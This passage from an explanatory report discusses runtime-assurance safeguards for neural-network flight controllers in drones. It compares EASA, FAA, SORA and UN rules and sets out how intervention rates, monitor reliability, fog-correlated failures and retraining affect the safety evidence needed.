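| EASA's AI material, proposals and guidance | EASA's summary asks for human override and recovery, but names no separate automatic safeguard | Not among the themes in EASA's summary | Verification across the operating domain, data quality, robustness and monitoring in service |
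| FAA Part 108, proposed rule | Limits on altitude and area apply to every controller | The operating limits do not specify this | Performance-based requirements for design and operation |
| SORA, accepted guidance | The drone must stay contained, whatever controls it | At stricter levels, no single failure may defeat containment | Depends on the risk of the flight |
| UN Regulation No. 157, binding where countries apply it | A safe stop, but no separation from learned parts | No, but a single perception error should not cause danger | Assessment of the safety concept, and tests |

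### Does a trusted monitor justify lighter assurance?

Hobbs and colleagues argue that runtime assurance removes the need to design the main controller to traditional safety standards, which may not suit it. F3269 also lets a manufacturer use software for which it has no conventional evidence, and upgrade that software after certification with few changes to the approval.

Bill Gray told The Air Current that the agents flown on the X-62A were "completely unproven", yet every test flight counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. A delivery drone has neither the X-62A's long-proven safety trips nor its safety pilot, so its manufacturer would need other evidence that it is safe.

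Nagarajan and colleagues, who include an FAA software specialist, explain that the safeguard's components need the same assurance level that the network's function would have required. If a failure of that function would be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need the highest level. This is still less work than assuring the network to that level if the components are much simpler. The manufacturer can also get partial credit for any assurance work it has done on the network.

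EASA accepts a similar principle for software tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. But a flight monitor verifies only part of the network's output. For example, it can check that a drone stays above the minimum altitude without checking that the drone delivers parcels to the right garden.

The main objection is that the more often the drone needs its safeguard, the more reliable the safeguard must be. If the network would cause an accident every time the safeguard failed, the accident rate is the rate of interventions multiplied by the probability that the safeguard fails when needed. Suppose the target is one accident in a billion flight hours. A safeguard needed once every 1,000 hours can fail at most once in a million interventions, but one needed every hour can fail at most once in a billion.

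The development tests of Auto GCAS could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 560. If the system intervened once every 1,000 hours, that evidence alone would support a claim of at most one accident in 560,000 hours. The system may be far more reliable, but a few thousand successful trials are not enough to show it, so the manufacturer would also need proofs and analyses of the safeguard's design.

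This arithmetic also supports a shorter test of the network. A manufacturer would need about three billion hours of representative flight without a dangerous error to show with 95 per cent confidence that such errors occur no more than once in a billion hours. Showing with the same confidence that the network triggers the safeguard no more than once in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without an intervention, which a small fleet could fly in a few months.

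Multiplying the rate at which the safeguard has to intervene by the rate at which it fails is misleading if the same conditions affect both. Suppose the safeguard fails once in a million interventions in clear weather and once in 1,000 in fog, and 90 per cent of interventions happen in fog. Overall, it fails about once in 1,100 interventions. The manufacturer therefore has to know in which conditions the safeguard has to intervene, as well as how often.

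A safeguard that works can still cause harm when it intervenes, for example by switching rapidly between controllers or making an aircraft climb into other traffic. F3269 requires the designer to prevent harmful jumps when control switches from one controller to another. It recommends, but does not require, preventing frequent switching and setting an acceptable false alarm rate, and it sets no maximum number of interventions. It also recommends against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

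A manufacturer could reasonably spend less effort explaining how its network works internally if it measured how often, and in what conditions, the network triggered the safeguard. Each retraining can change those figures. For example, a new version that delivers parcels faster might fly closer to the trigger height and need ten times as many interventions. The safeguard would then have to be ten times as reliable to keep the same accident rate, even though its own code had not changed.
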